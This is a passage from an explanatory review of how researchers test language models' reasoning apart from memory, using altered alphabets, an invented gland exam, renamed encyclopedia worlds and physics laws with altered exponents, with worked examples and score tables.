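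The control is still incomplete because it gives the model the interval, so it does not test whether the model can identify an interval from an example. The researchers also limited answers to ten tokens, or a few words, which left the models no room to write out their working. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, use a more direct control on a different set of puzzles. They assess the rule a model states as well as its answer, and run the tests with and without Python.

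The change in people's scores from one alphabet to another is more informative than the level of those scores, because it shows whether the new version is harder for people too. The children did worse than GPT-4o in the Latin alphabet, but their scores did not fall in the other two. As Hodel and West pointed out, adults outperform children on such tasks, and nobody concludes that children cannot reason. The level also depends on who takes the test. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the simple puzzles than the students whom GPT-3 had beaten.

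### When people reason worse about unbelievable things

Some changes of content do impair people's reasoning. People reason more accurately when the logical answer agrees with what they believe, which psychologists call a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with several models on three tasks, using newly written problems to avoid contamination.

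The easiest task was to complete a comparison such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models were nearly always right, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy.

The second task was to judge whether an argument was logically valid. Take the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the same reasoning would also show that dogs are flowers. In an earlier experiment by other psychologists, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues found that believability significantly affected the judgments of people and every model (p ≤ 0.01), mainly because they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

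The hardest task was the selection task, also devised by Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The task is to pick the two cards that could reveal a breach of the rule. The answer is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. The task is easier when the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. In this study people had to choose exactly two cards, which gave them a one in six chance of guessing correctly, and overall they did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15% did beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The advantage of realistic rules was significant for people and for three of the five models, and marginal for the other two.

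A drop under a false premise does not prove that a model cannot reason, because people's scores drop too. The cause may differ between people and models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy human errors from their training text, or that people and models may both learn to favour believable conclusions because these are usually true.

Content effects are a much weaker excuse for the models' drops on letter strings. People kept their scores on the simple puzzles when they faced the same strange alphabets. The models did worst with symbols, even though a row of symbols does not contradict anything they have learned about the order of letters. Interference from the ordinary alphabet can explain some errors with shuffled letters, but it cannot be the main cause of the further drop with symbols.

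### Concessions and later models

Both sides have limited their claims. Webb and colleagues concede that people do not write code to count letters, and that their findings apply only to analogy. In other kinds of reasoning, such as the logic puzzles of the eleven-task study, models may still depend on retrieving similar material. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that language models may be capable of some abstract reasoning, and that the version with code matched or exceeded people on several types of puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell did not test step-by-step prompting or reasoning models, though both sides regard simple prompts without examples as especially informative.

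GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, still scored 37 and 22 points lower with the symbols than with the Latin alphabet. None of these studies tested a reasoning model. The nearest evidence comes from *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), which used matrix puzzles in text form. When the range of numbers grew from 10 to 1,000, o1's overall accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 86%, and o3-mini's fell from 86.6% to 81%. Their accuracy on arithmetic fell further, from 79.7% to 68.2% for o1 and from 81.4% to 60.8% for o3-mini. Harder execution still lowered these models' accuracy, but much less than the shuffled alphabet had lowered GPT-4's. Newer models routinely work through problems at length and run code, so they can probably solve the simple letter strings in any alphabet.

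## An invented gland and a renamed encyclopedia

Science exams, unlike letter puzzles, are full of facts, and two studies tried to stop models from recalling facts in written tests. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented a human gland and wrote an exam about it. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, took thousands of real encyclopedia subjects and renamed the people, places and institutions. Without any source material, models correctly answered 64% of the questions about the gland and almost none of those about the renamed world.

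### The Glianorex

The Glianorex is an imaginary gland near the heart that releases hormones in response to emotion. A physician wrote a short description of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, receptors, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each expanded the description into an English textbook of about 35,000 words, one subsection at a time. An earlier version of the study, *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models* (2024), used only GPT-4.

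The same two models wrote the exam. For each question, the researchers supplied a passage from the textbook and asked for a very complicated question that required several steps of reasoning and had four options, one of them correct. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 264 questions and Claude 224, and both models translated their work into French. The researchers shuffled the options so that the correct answer could not be guessed from its position.

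Two physicians gave 100 of the English questions average ratings of 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7, where 7 meant the standard of the US medical licensing exam. They also tried to answer the questions without having seen the textbook, and each got 27% right. Guessing would give about 25%, and any score from 17% to 33% on 100 questions is consistent with guessing. The physicians said they had resorted to guesswork because the questions relied on invented terms and often tested recall.

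The 14 language models had not seen the textbook either, but they averaged 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. GPT-4o did best overall, with 74% on GPT-4 Turbo's English questions and 72% on Claude's. Even Mistral-7B, a small general model, got 59% and 54%.

Training on real medical exam questions seemed to help with the fictional exam in English. Meerkat-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained on medical multiple-choice questions, beat the original by 7 points on GPT-4 Turbo's English questions and by 3 on Claude's. In French, it did no better on Claude's questions and 7 points worse on GPT-4 Turbo's. Models that scored higher on MedQA, a set of real licensing-exam questions, also tended to score higher on the Glianorex in English (R² = 0.60). Griot and colleagues suspect that some of the progress on medical benchmarks comes from models getting better at spotting patterns in exam questions.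 But general ability could also explain the correlation, since a stronger model probably knows more medicine and guesses better.

### How an exam gives its answers away

To find the source of the scores, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the four options without the question. The table shows the model's average accuracy across the two languages.

| What the model saw | Accuracy (%) |
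|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 25.0 |
| The options only | 46.5 |
| The question and the options | 70.1 |
| The textbook, the question and the options | not tested |

With only the options, the model scored about 21 points above guessing, and adding the question raised its score by another 24. When asked to work step by step, it scored 70.3%, almost the same as without that instruction. This version of DeepSeek-V3 dates from March 2025, after the first version of the study, so its training data may have included some of the questions. Contamination is unlikely to explain much of its score, because GPT-4o, which came out before the study, did about as well.

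A doctor could probably answer one of the published questions from general medical knowledge, without having heard of the Glianorex. It describes a 45-year-old man who works night shifts and has mood swings and tremors. He exercises little, drinks alcohol and eats processed food low in micronutrients, and his family has a history of Emotional Intensity Disease, one of the gland's disorders. The correct option recommends a blood-marker test, a supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, better alignment with the body clock and stress management. Nearly every item addresses a detail in the question, and two of the wrong options propose surgery and a transplant. The physicians' scores suggest that few of the questions were this easy for them.

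Sometimes a solver can narrow down the options without reading the question. In one of the French examples, a man with the same disease sleeps badly, and each option names a diagnostic method, the hormone responsible and a treatment:

| Option | Method | Hormone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C-ELIS | Nocturnin | Drugs that target Nocturnin production |
| B | Synaptic tests | Somnolabilin | Changes in lifestyle |
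| C | C-ELIS | Somnolabilin | Drugs that target Somnolabilin production |
| D | Sleep recordings | Nocturnin | Chronotherapy |

Among the options, C-ELIS and drug treatment each appear twice, and the other methods appear once each. People and models often write wrong options by changing parts of the correct one, so the correct option tends to share the most with the others. That leaves A and C. The patient in the question has too much Somnolabilin at night, and reducing an overproduced hormone makes medical sense, so C is the better guess. C is correct, so a solver can reach the right answer without knowing what C-ELIS is.

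The names also help, because a reader can often infer a function from a name coined to suit it. "Somnolabilin" contains the Latin word for sleep, and another of the gland's hormones is called "Neurostabilin".

Length is another common giveaway, because question writers tend to qualify the correct option more carefully. In the night-shift worker example, the correct option is by far the longest. But DeepSeek-V3 did not seem to choose by length, since the options it picked did not differ significantly in length from the ones it rejected.

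Several of these methods appear in DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning. In one case, the reason given for preferring an option was that highly specific answers are often correct in exams. In another, it was that the option was the most "constructed". The model also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones and made up facts about the gland, which usually led to a wrong answer. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model chose its answer, especially here, because DeepSeek-V3 was about as accurate without it.

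Models can also answer some real exam questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three well-known benchmarks. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. One question was about how best to demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle as the odd one out.

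Balepur and colleagues argue that such success is not always a flaw. The models often recalled relevant facts, eliminated impossible options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question on the school science set, its guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where it answered correctly and 9% where it answered wrongly. Reconstructing a question from its options takes some skill. But a tester learns little about whether a model can reason from new facts about a gland if the model can reach its score without them.

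### Exams written by models

Models wrote the exam questions, which may have made the exam easier for other models. *Silencer* (2025) found that models do too well on benchmarks they generate themselves because the wording is familiar, the topics tend to be ones they are good at, and their own judgement determines which answers count as correct. The last cause had the largest effect. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that, in tests of machine translation, each model's benchmark favoured the model that had made it.

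GPT-4 Turbo was the only model to both write and answer Glianorex questions, and it did no better on its own questions than on Claude's. In English it answered 65% of its own questions and 69% of Claude's correctly, and in French it answered 68% of each correctly. An advantage on questions a model wrote itself therefore cannot explain why all 14 models scored so high.

A broader resemblance between models might explain why other models could guess the details in the textbooks. Models are trained on much of the same text, so they may produce similar disease mechanisms, hormone names and wrong answer options. The physician's description guided the textbooks, but models supplied most of the detail. Questions written by people from the same textbooks would have tested this explanation, but Griot and colleagues had none. They do not think that such biases fully explain the gap between models and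 physicians.

### One set of facts under two sets of names

Gu and colleagues based their invented facts on Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". They took a densely connected set of subjects and replaced each proper name with a fictional one of the same type. Vancouver became Metronis, and George Vancouver, after whom the real city is named, became Altheon Metronis so that a reader could still see the connection. They moved all dates forward by 39 years, which kept events in order. They left out most other numbers because these can identify the original subject, as a height of 8,848 metres identifies Everest.

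GPT-5-mini then wrote an article about each subject, using the invented names first because a model writing about the real Austria might add details about Vienna from its training data. Swapping the real names back in produced a second collection with nearly identical sentences. For example, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, appears in the first collection as Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974.

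To check the disguise, the researchers told GPT-5-mini that the invented names stood for real ones and had it guess the subject of each article. They removed every article it recognised. The finished collections have 6,290 articles each and cover about 161,000 facts. Human reviewers compared 798 facts with the articles and found no contradictions. The whole process cost $372 in model fees.

SynthWorlds is a renamed task, so models can still use general knowledge, such as that hospitals employ doctors. Gu and colleagues define the *knowledge advantage gap* as

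KA = P(real names) − P(invented names)

where P is a model's performance on the same task in each collection. The gap is therefore the drop that results from renaming. In an experimental task, testers could make a similar comparison by giving genes real or invented names.

### What a search recovers

The first task was to answer 1,200 questions that each required a chain of two to four facts from different articles. One question was "Who is the city where Ryan Reynolds was born named after?" In the other collection, the same question was about Derek Veylan. Each answer was a name or a date, which the model had to produce without multiple-choice options.

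Gu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one. If the correct answer is "George Vancouver" and a model writes "Captain George Vancouver", 2/3 of the model's words are correct and it includes 2/2 of the words in the correct answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

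The researchers tried four settings. In the closed-book setting, the model had no articles. In the second, a search system fetched articles once before the model answered. In the third, the model alternated between searching and reasoning, so it could use what it had just read to guide its next search. In the last, the researchers gave the model all the articles it needed, mixed with irrelevant ones to make ten in total. Each cell of the table gives the score with real names, then with invented names.

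| Model | Closed book | One search | Repeated search | Articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 → 0.2 | 49.8 → 24.4 | 54.3 → 38.1 | 88.1 → 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 → 0.6 | 37.3 → 17.2 | 46.8 → 38.3 | 75.4 → 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 → 1.8 | 43.5 → 22.1 | 38.3 → 23.6 | 73.6 → 82.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 → 1.6 | 41.0 → 20.2 | 30.7 → 18.4 | 66.4 → 76.7 |

The models' closed-book scores were close to zero with invented names, so the questions alone revealed almost nothing about the answers. With real names, the models scored about 20 from memory.

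A single search helped in both collections but more with real names, so GPT-5-mini's gap grew from 21.4 to 25.4 points. This is probably because a search system built on a language model may link Ryan Reynolds with Vancouver even though the question doesn't mention the city, but it can't link Derek Veylan with Metronis until it has read Veylan's article. The first five articles found for GPT-5-mini included 56% of the needed ones with real names and 45% with invented names.

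Repeated searching reduced GPT-5-mini's gap to 16.2 points and Gemini's to 8.5, which fits this explanation, since a model could read about Veylan and then search for Metronis. The two gpt-oss models also had smaller gaps, but mainly because their scores with real names fell. Gu and colleagues found that these models had trouble with the format the method required.

With all the articles supplied, the gap disappeared. GPT-5-mini did about equally well in both collections, and the other three models did 5 to 10 points better with invented names. On these questions, unfamiliar names did not stop the models from connecting facts in the supplied articles. When the models had to search, their remaining disadvantage with invented names came mostly from not finding the right articles.

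Gu and colleagues suggest that recalled facts about real people interfered with the models' use of the text. One of the real-name questions leads to William I of Germany and the conflict he took part in. The expected answer is the Napoleonic Wars, in which he fought as a young man, but a model that associates him with the Franco-Prussian War could easily give that instead. Tighidet and colleagues found something similar when they changed only some of the names in a passage. In both studies, a familiar name could trigger recall of a fact that the text did not support.

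### Finding a way through the links

In the second task, a model had to get from one article to another by clicking links, as in a game played on Wikipedia. It had at most 30 steps, and the shortest routes had a median length of five. In one version the model saw only the links on each page, and in the other it could also read the articles. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 searches that reached the target, first with real names and then with invented ones.

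| Model | Links only | Links and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 → 19.8 | 52.3 → 30.6 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3 → 17.4 | 49.4 → 31.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.6 → 16.2 | 45.4 → 28.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 → 16.2 | 45.6 → 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 → 15.6 | 41.5 → 28.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 → 13.2 | 31.5 → 22.4 |

Reading the text helped every model more when the names were invented. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose by 10.8 points with invented names and by 1.5 with real ones, which cut the gap between the two conditions from 31.0 points to 21.7.

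Unlike the gap on the questions, this gap did not close when the models had the same text in both worlds. A model looking for the Brussels area can head for Ghent because it knows that both are in Belgium, even if no page has mentioned Belgium yet. When the names were real and the models saw only links, GPT-5-mini referred to something it had not yet seen in 48% of its steps, and Gemini in 60%. When they could also read the articles, the figures fell to 35% and 15%.

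This gap does not show that the models reason badly. Someone who knows geography already partly knows how the real collection fits together, and would presumably also do worse on the other collection, where that knowledge doesn't apply. Gu and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear whether the models depend on such knowledge more than a person would. The result still matters for a scientist's assistant, because a new field offers no such knowledge to recall, and a score from familiar material would overstate how well the assistant navigates there.

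### The withheld-material baseline

The Glianorex exam shows that using invented facts does not guarantee that a question requires reasoning, or even knowledge of those facts. A tester can check whether the answers depend on the source material by running the test with and without it. The score without it is the withheld-material baseline. SynthWorlds includes both runs, and its closed-book baseline is near zero. No model was given the Glianorex textbook, so the published scores are all baselines that could be compared with scores from a run that supplied it.

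Suppose that a model answers 100 four-option questions about an invented organ. It gets 82 right with the textbook and 64 right without it. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a solver who knows nothing gets 25% right, so it gives (82 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 76%. But this model gets 64% right without the textbook, so the correction should start there:

(82 − 64) / (100 − 64) = 18/36 = 50%

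Without the textbook the model missed 36 questions, and with it the model missed only 18. The textbook therefore removed half of the errors.

Suppose a second model gets 73 right with the textbook and 40 without it. Its corrected score is 33/60, or 55%. The first model has the higher raw score, but the second gained more from the material. Comparing their raw scores would mostly have measured how well they guess.

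The calculation assumes that the textbook never turns a right answer into a wrong one, and some of the 18 extra answers could be lucky guesses. Repeating both runs with the options in different orders would reduce the effect of lucky guesses. A third run, with only the options shown, helps to locate a leak. If the score stays high, the clues are in the options, and if it falls to 25%, they must be in the question.

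Testers can also apply the check to each question. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and other documents about fictional events, along with questions about them. GPT-4o then tried each question with and without the relevant document, and the multiple-choice tests used only the questions it could not answer without the document. The researchers added the answer options after this check, so the options could have introduced new clues. A stronger model might also guess answers that GPT-4o could not. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags faulty questions by a majority vote of three strong models, which answer from the options alone.

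Another remedy is to withhold the options until the model has finished reasoning. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to other performance if the models reasoned first. Gu and colleagues went further and removed the options altogether, though this makes long answers harder to mark.

A baseline near zero shows that the answer depends on the source, but the model may only have to look it up. For example, the weight of the Glianorex in grams would be almost impossible to guess without the textbook, but a model that had it would only need to find the right sentence.

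## Physical laws with altered exponents and terms

In a law-discovery task, the tester hides a formula in a simulator, and the model has to infer it by taking measurements.

Suppose that the simulator gives the force between two objects and the model can vary only the distance between them. The force is 10 at distance 1 and 1.25 at distance 4. An inverse-square law would give 10/4² = 0.625 at distance 4, so these measurements rule out the law that most people who have studied physics would try first. They still fit many other laws, including one where the force falls as distance to the power 1.5 (10/4^1.5 = 1.25) and one where it halves with each unit of distance (10/2³ = 1.25).

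A measurement at distance 9 distinguishes the power law, which predicts 10/27, or 0.370, from the halving law, which predicts 10/2⁸, or 0.039. A measurement at distance 2 would separate them less sharply, since the predictions there are 3.54 and 5. The choice of distance matters because models are usually allowed a limited number of observations, and two would not have been enough to identify this law, however well the model reasoned.

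Suppose the third measurement is 0.370. The tester can ask for accurate predictions or for law recovery, which means stating the correct form of the law. A model that submits an exponent of 1.52 instead of 1.5 has the wrong law, though its predictions at distances 4 and 9 are within 5% of the measurements. A good fit also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions outside the measured range. For example, the quadratic curve that passes exactly through all three measurements gives a force of 27.9 at distance 16, where the power law gives 0.156.

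### Twelve laws, each altered in nine ways

Gravity that falls as distance to the power 1.5 is one of the altered laws that Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, hid in their simulators. They took one law from each of 12 areas of physics, including gravitation, refraction, radioactive decay and the speed of sound. They then altered each law in three ways and made every alteration progressively harder, as in this example:

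| Version | Law of gravitation |
|---|---|
| Real | F = G m₁m₂/r² |
| Easy | F = G′ m₁m₂/r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′ (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 |
| Hard | F = G′ (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 |

The altered formula must still give a force in newtons, so the units of the constant change with the law. In the easy version, G′ has units of N·m^1.5/kg². Without this adjustment, a model could reject the altered law just by checking its units.

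An altered law can have consistent units and still be implausible. In one altered version of gravity, the force depends on only one of the two masses, so two bodies would pull on each other unequally. Such violations did not seem to make the laws harder to find. Average accuracy across all the models was 57.6% on easy laws that broke a symmetry of this kind and 52.8% on easy laws that broke no such principle.

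Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model sets the masses and the distance and reads off the force. In the other two, it gets only the output of a larger system. To find an altered law for the speed of sound, for example, it chooses the properties of a gas and the distance to a wall, and the simulator returns the time an echo takes to come back. The model can use the fact that this time is twice the distance divided by the speed to calculate the speed, and then look for the law. Complex systems have an average of 2.4 of these intermediate equations, compared with 1.75 for simple ones.

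A model may take up to 20 measurements in each of ten rounds. Another language model then judges whether the submitted formula is equivalent to the true one. The judge ignores the values of constants and the order of terms, but every exponent must match exactly, so 1.52 in place of 1.5 would fail. In a trial on 120 pairs of formulas, the judge agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also measured how well each submitted formula predicted 5,000 new results.

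In a baseline that withheld the measurements, three models got every law wrong, even with a hint that the law was not the usual one. One of them, GPT-4.1, had scored 35% without data on an older benchmark that only rearranges real equations. Altering the laws therefore prevented recall, at least for these models.

### Scores in the altered worlds

GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the laws, the most of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 65.4%. The three models without reasoning training all scored below 10%.

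Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores, for three lighter models, in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered 66.5% of the laws, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 46.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 37.7%. They then added a program that records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and has the model review the record before submitting. This raised the scores to 72.1%, 60.9% and 53.0%. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

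The table shows the percentages of easy, medium and hard laws that two of the models recovered. GPT-5 could run Python code in these tests, which lowered its overall score slightly, to 73.3%. Muse-Glimmer's scores are from tests without the added program.

| Setting | GPT-5 (easy / medium / hard) | Muse-Glimmer-30B (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Law measured directly | 90.3 / 89.6 / 82.6 | 94.4 / 90.3 / 56.9 |
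| Simple system | 88.2 / 78.5 / 59.0 | 94.4 / 81.9 / 38.9 |
| Complex system | 74.3 / 59.0 / 38.2 | 76.4 / 52.8 / 12.5 |

Every law in the table contradicts textbook physics, so the contradiction alone cannot explain why Muse-Glimmer's score falls from 94.4% to 12.5%. Longer formulas and more elaborate systems are harder in themselves. PySR, a conventional program that evolves formulas to fit data and has no stored knowledge of physics, also did worse as the laws got harder. When the law could be measured directly, PySR recovered 83.3% of easy laws, 25.0% of medium ones and none of the hard ones, though its numerical predictions were still about as accurate as those of the reasoning models.

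Small measurement errors also hurt law recovery more than prediction. When Zheng and colleagues added random noise, even the lowest level reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy at recovering laws by 12% to 16%. As they increased the noise a thousandfold, the model recovered fewer and fewer laws, but its prediction error stayed fairly stable.

Memory interfered in some runs. In one task, the heat needed to warm an object depended on its specific heat to the power 2.5. Without code, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated this exponent from the data and submitted the right law. With code, it tried a few whole-number exponents, found that none fitted, and submitted the textbook formula, which its own results had ruled out. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made a related error in 15.7% of runs, keeping a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it. In 25.1% of runs, it made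 claims that its own data did not support.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which reuses NewtonBench, points out that the model already knows which variables matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), whose simulated worlds have unfamiliar forces, makes a similar criticism of recent interactive physics benchmarks in general. Like WhatIfBench, NewtonBench has no default version, so its scores do not show how much the alterations lower a model's performance.

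### Removing the clues instead of changing the law

In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) instead kept the real laws and gradually removed the information that would help a model recognise them. A model told that it is timing a pendulum of adjustable length can recall the formula and check it with a measurement or two, but a model told only that var_1 affects an unnamed output has to find the formula by experiment.

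The researchers built simulators from 97 physics problems and allowed each model 100 experiments per problem. The model could also check one hypothesis against the true law before giving its final answer. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Information supplied | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the problem, meanings of the variables, usual symbols | 66.0 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
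| Meanings of the variables, usual symbols | 49.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Usual symbols only | 36.1 | 32.0 | 21.6 |
| Labels such as var_1 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.4 |

Claude's low scores are hard to compare with the others, because the researchers limited it to 5,000 tokens of output and allowed the other two 50,000.

The law behind each problem is the same in all four rows, so the missing information alone lowered the scores of Gemini and o4-mini by about 35 points. A model with the full description could in principle derive the law from known physics before taking any measurements, even if it didn't remember the exact formula. The full description helped most on large problems. Both models solved some problems with ten or more variables when they had it, and none when they had less information.

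When o4-mini succeeded, it had used an average of about seven experiments with the full description and 20 with only the labels. A model that cannot rely on memory therefore needs more data to reach the same law.

An altered law takes away the same kind of help, because the formula a model remembers no longer applies. The score could drop for that reason alone, even if the model gave up the old formula at once. Chen and colleagues also found problems that a model solved with less information and failed with more. The additional information may have misled the model, or the result may have varied from run to run.

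### The same simulator under two laws

In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) provided the comparison that NewtonBench lacks by pairing each original law with a counterfactual one that has the same controls, ranges and outputs. The historical collection has 20 laws, including those of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. The recent collection has 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the tested models' training cutoffs. The prompt includes a warning that the world "may differ from familiar laws".

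The researchers set two kinds of task. In identification, the model gets both formulas, combined into one with an unknown number s:

prediction = (1 − s) × original + s × counterfactual

The number s is always 0 or 1, and the model must find out which. In the force example, the formula would be (1 − s) × 10/r² + s × 10/r^1.5. At distance 4 this gives 0.625 + 0.625s, so a measurement of 1.25 means s is 1 and the counterfactual law is true. In open discovery, the model gets no formulas and has to construct its own.

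Zhao and colleagues ran each task in three ways, giving the model no data, a fixed set of observations (usually four), or the results of experiments it chose. When choosing experiments, the model had to maintain at least two hypotheses, predict the result of each experiment under each hypothesis, and state its confidence in each hypothesis. It could stop only when its confidence in one hypothesis passed a threshold.

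The looser of two marking standards required every prediction on a hidden set of inputs to fall within a set tolerance. The strict one also required the formula to match the true one exactly. GPT-6 Astra separately graded the written explanations, but its grades were a poor guide to the other results. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on the altered recent laws, its explanations averaged 0.815 out of 1, but it recovered only 1.4% of the laws exactly.

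Zhao and colleagues report that with four fixed observations, the nine models in open discovery recovered an average of 58.6% of the historical originals exactly, though the scores in their table average 52.4%. Every model scored zero on the historical counterfactuals. The drop was smaller for the recent laws, from 17.0% to 8.6% by the table's figures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' prior beliefs about well-known laws may keep them from accepting the altered ones.

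### Whether familiar laws hold models back

If a model could not give up a familiar law, it should also fail when it is shown the alternative. The table shows the percentage of historical laws that each model identified under strict marking, again with four fixed observations.

| Model | Original true | Counterfactual true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.3 | 85.0 |
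| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 81.7 | 38.3 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 78.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 36.7 | 1.7 |

GPT-6 Astra identified the counterfactuals slightly more often than the originals. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra also did well on both. These models readily chose an unfamiliar law when it was among the options and the data supported it, but none of them recovered any of the historical counterfactuals in open discovery with the same number of observations. A bias toward the old law therefore cannot be the main reason they failed in open discovery.

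The other five models lost 35 to 50 points even when given both formulas. Familiar priors may well have lowered their scores, though the models may also have had trouble calculating with the longer counterfactual formulas.

The recent laws provide a second test, because no model can have memorised them if the reported training dates are right. Without data, none of the nine models stated one exactly. Yet exact recovery fell by about half when the researchers altered these laws. The models had no specific formula to recall, though they may have had general expectations about what laws look like.

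The larger drop on the historical laws is weak evidence for the effect of memory, because Zhao and colleagues altered the two collections differently. For example, one recent relation states that davemaoite, a mineral deep in the Earth's mantle, changes crystal structure at 533 + 2.4P kelvin, where P is the pressure in gigapascals. The counterfactual version replaces this straight line with a curve that meets it at both ends of the permitted range. Many of the alterations to the historical laws are more complicated.

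The types of error are also evidence against familiar priors as the cause, at least for the strongest model. A model relying on its memory of Kepler's law would submit that law. GPT-6 Astra's most common failure, 48% of the total, was failing to recover the exact equation, and Zhao and colleagues note that powerful models tend to fit polynomials instead of proposing a physical relation.

NewtonBench gives little sign that models have more trouble with altered versions of more familiar laws. The models it tested averaged 48.6% accuracy on altered versions of Newton's law of gravity, but only 18.1% on altered versions of the Bose–Einstein distribution, which is much less familiar. The formulas also differ in difficulty, so this comparison cannot rule out interference from memory of the original laws, but any interference was too weak to make gravity the harder of the two.

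### Too few observations

Four observations are often too few to determine an unfamiliar law. One of the historical laws in SciGame is Poiseuille's, which gives the flow of liquid through a tube from the pressure, the tube's radius and length, and the liquid's viscosity. Even a solver who knows that the flow is a constant multiplied by some power of each of these must still find five numbers, the constant and four exponents, and four measurements cannot determine them all. A solver who remembers Poiseuille's law already knows the exponents.

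Memory therefore helps more when data are scarce. A solver with no memory of physics, and so no mistaken beliefs about it, would also fail on many of the counterfactuals, but it would fail on many of the originals too, so its two scores would differ much less.

The next table gives GPT-6 Astra's results in open discovery, as percentages of runs. Each arrow runs from the original laws to their counterfactuals.

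| Observations | Standard | Historical laws | Recent laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed | Exact formula | 66.7 → 0.0 | 20.8 → 9.7 |
| Four fixed | Accurate predictions | 100.0 → 20.0 | 90.3 → 41.7 |
| Chosen by the model | Exact formula | 63.3 → 1.7 | 19.4 → 16.7 |
| Chosen by the model | Accurate predictions | 100.0 → 95.0 | 100.0 → 98.6 |

When success means predicting accurately, the drop on historical laws is 80 points if the model gets four fixed observations and 5 points if it can keep experimenting. Most of the 80-point drop therefore came from a shortage of data. GPT-6 Astra could learn to predict nearly all of the altered worlds with enough measurements.

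Doubling the number of fixed observations from four to eight also raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of accurate predictions on the altered recent laws, from 41.7% to 65.3% of runs. When it chose its own experiments, it had solved only 30.6% of runs by the eighth observation, but this figure understates what it could have predicted by then because it counts only runs in which the model had already submitted an answer. Successful runs on these laws mostly took 9 to 64 observations, while those on the original laws usually took 3 to 6.

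Zhao and colleagues argue that models are limited more by the relation they infer than by the evidence they collect. When models chose their own experiments, successful runs stopped after 1.3 to 2.5 observations on average, while unsuccessful ones continued for 7 to 20. But these averages appear to include the identification tasks, which a single observation can settle. They show that models finish easy tasks quickly, but are weak evidence of how much data an altered law requires.

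Weaker models did worse when they had to choose their own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 20.8% of the recent originals exactly from four fixed observations, but 6.9% when it chose its own. Qwen3.6 Plus fell from 36.7% to 1.7% on identifying historical originals. Memory of the familiar law cannot have caused that drop, because the familiar law was the right answer. The demands of the procedure may have caused it, since a run also counts as a failure if the model breaks the stopping rule.

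### Longer formulas and exact matches

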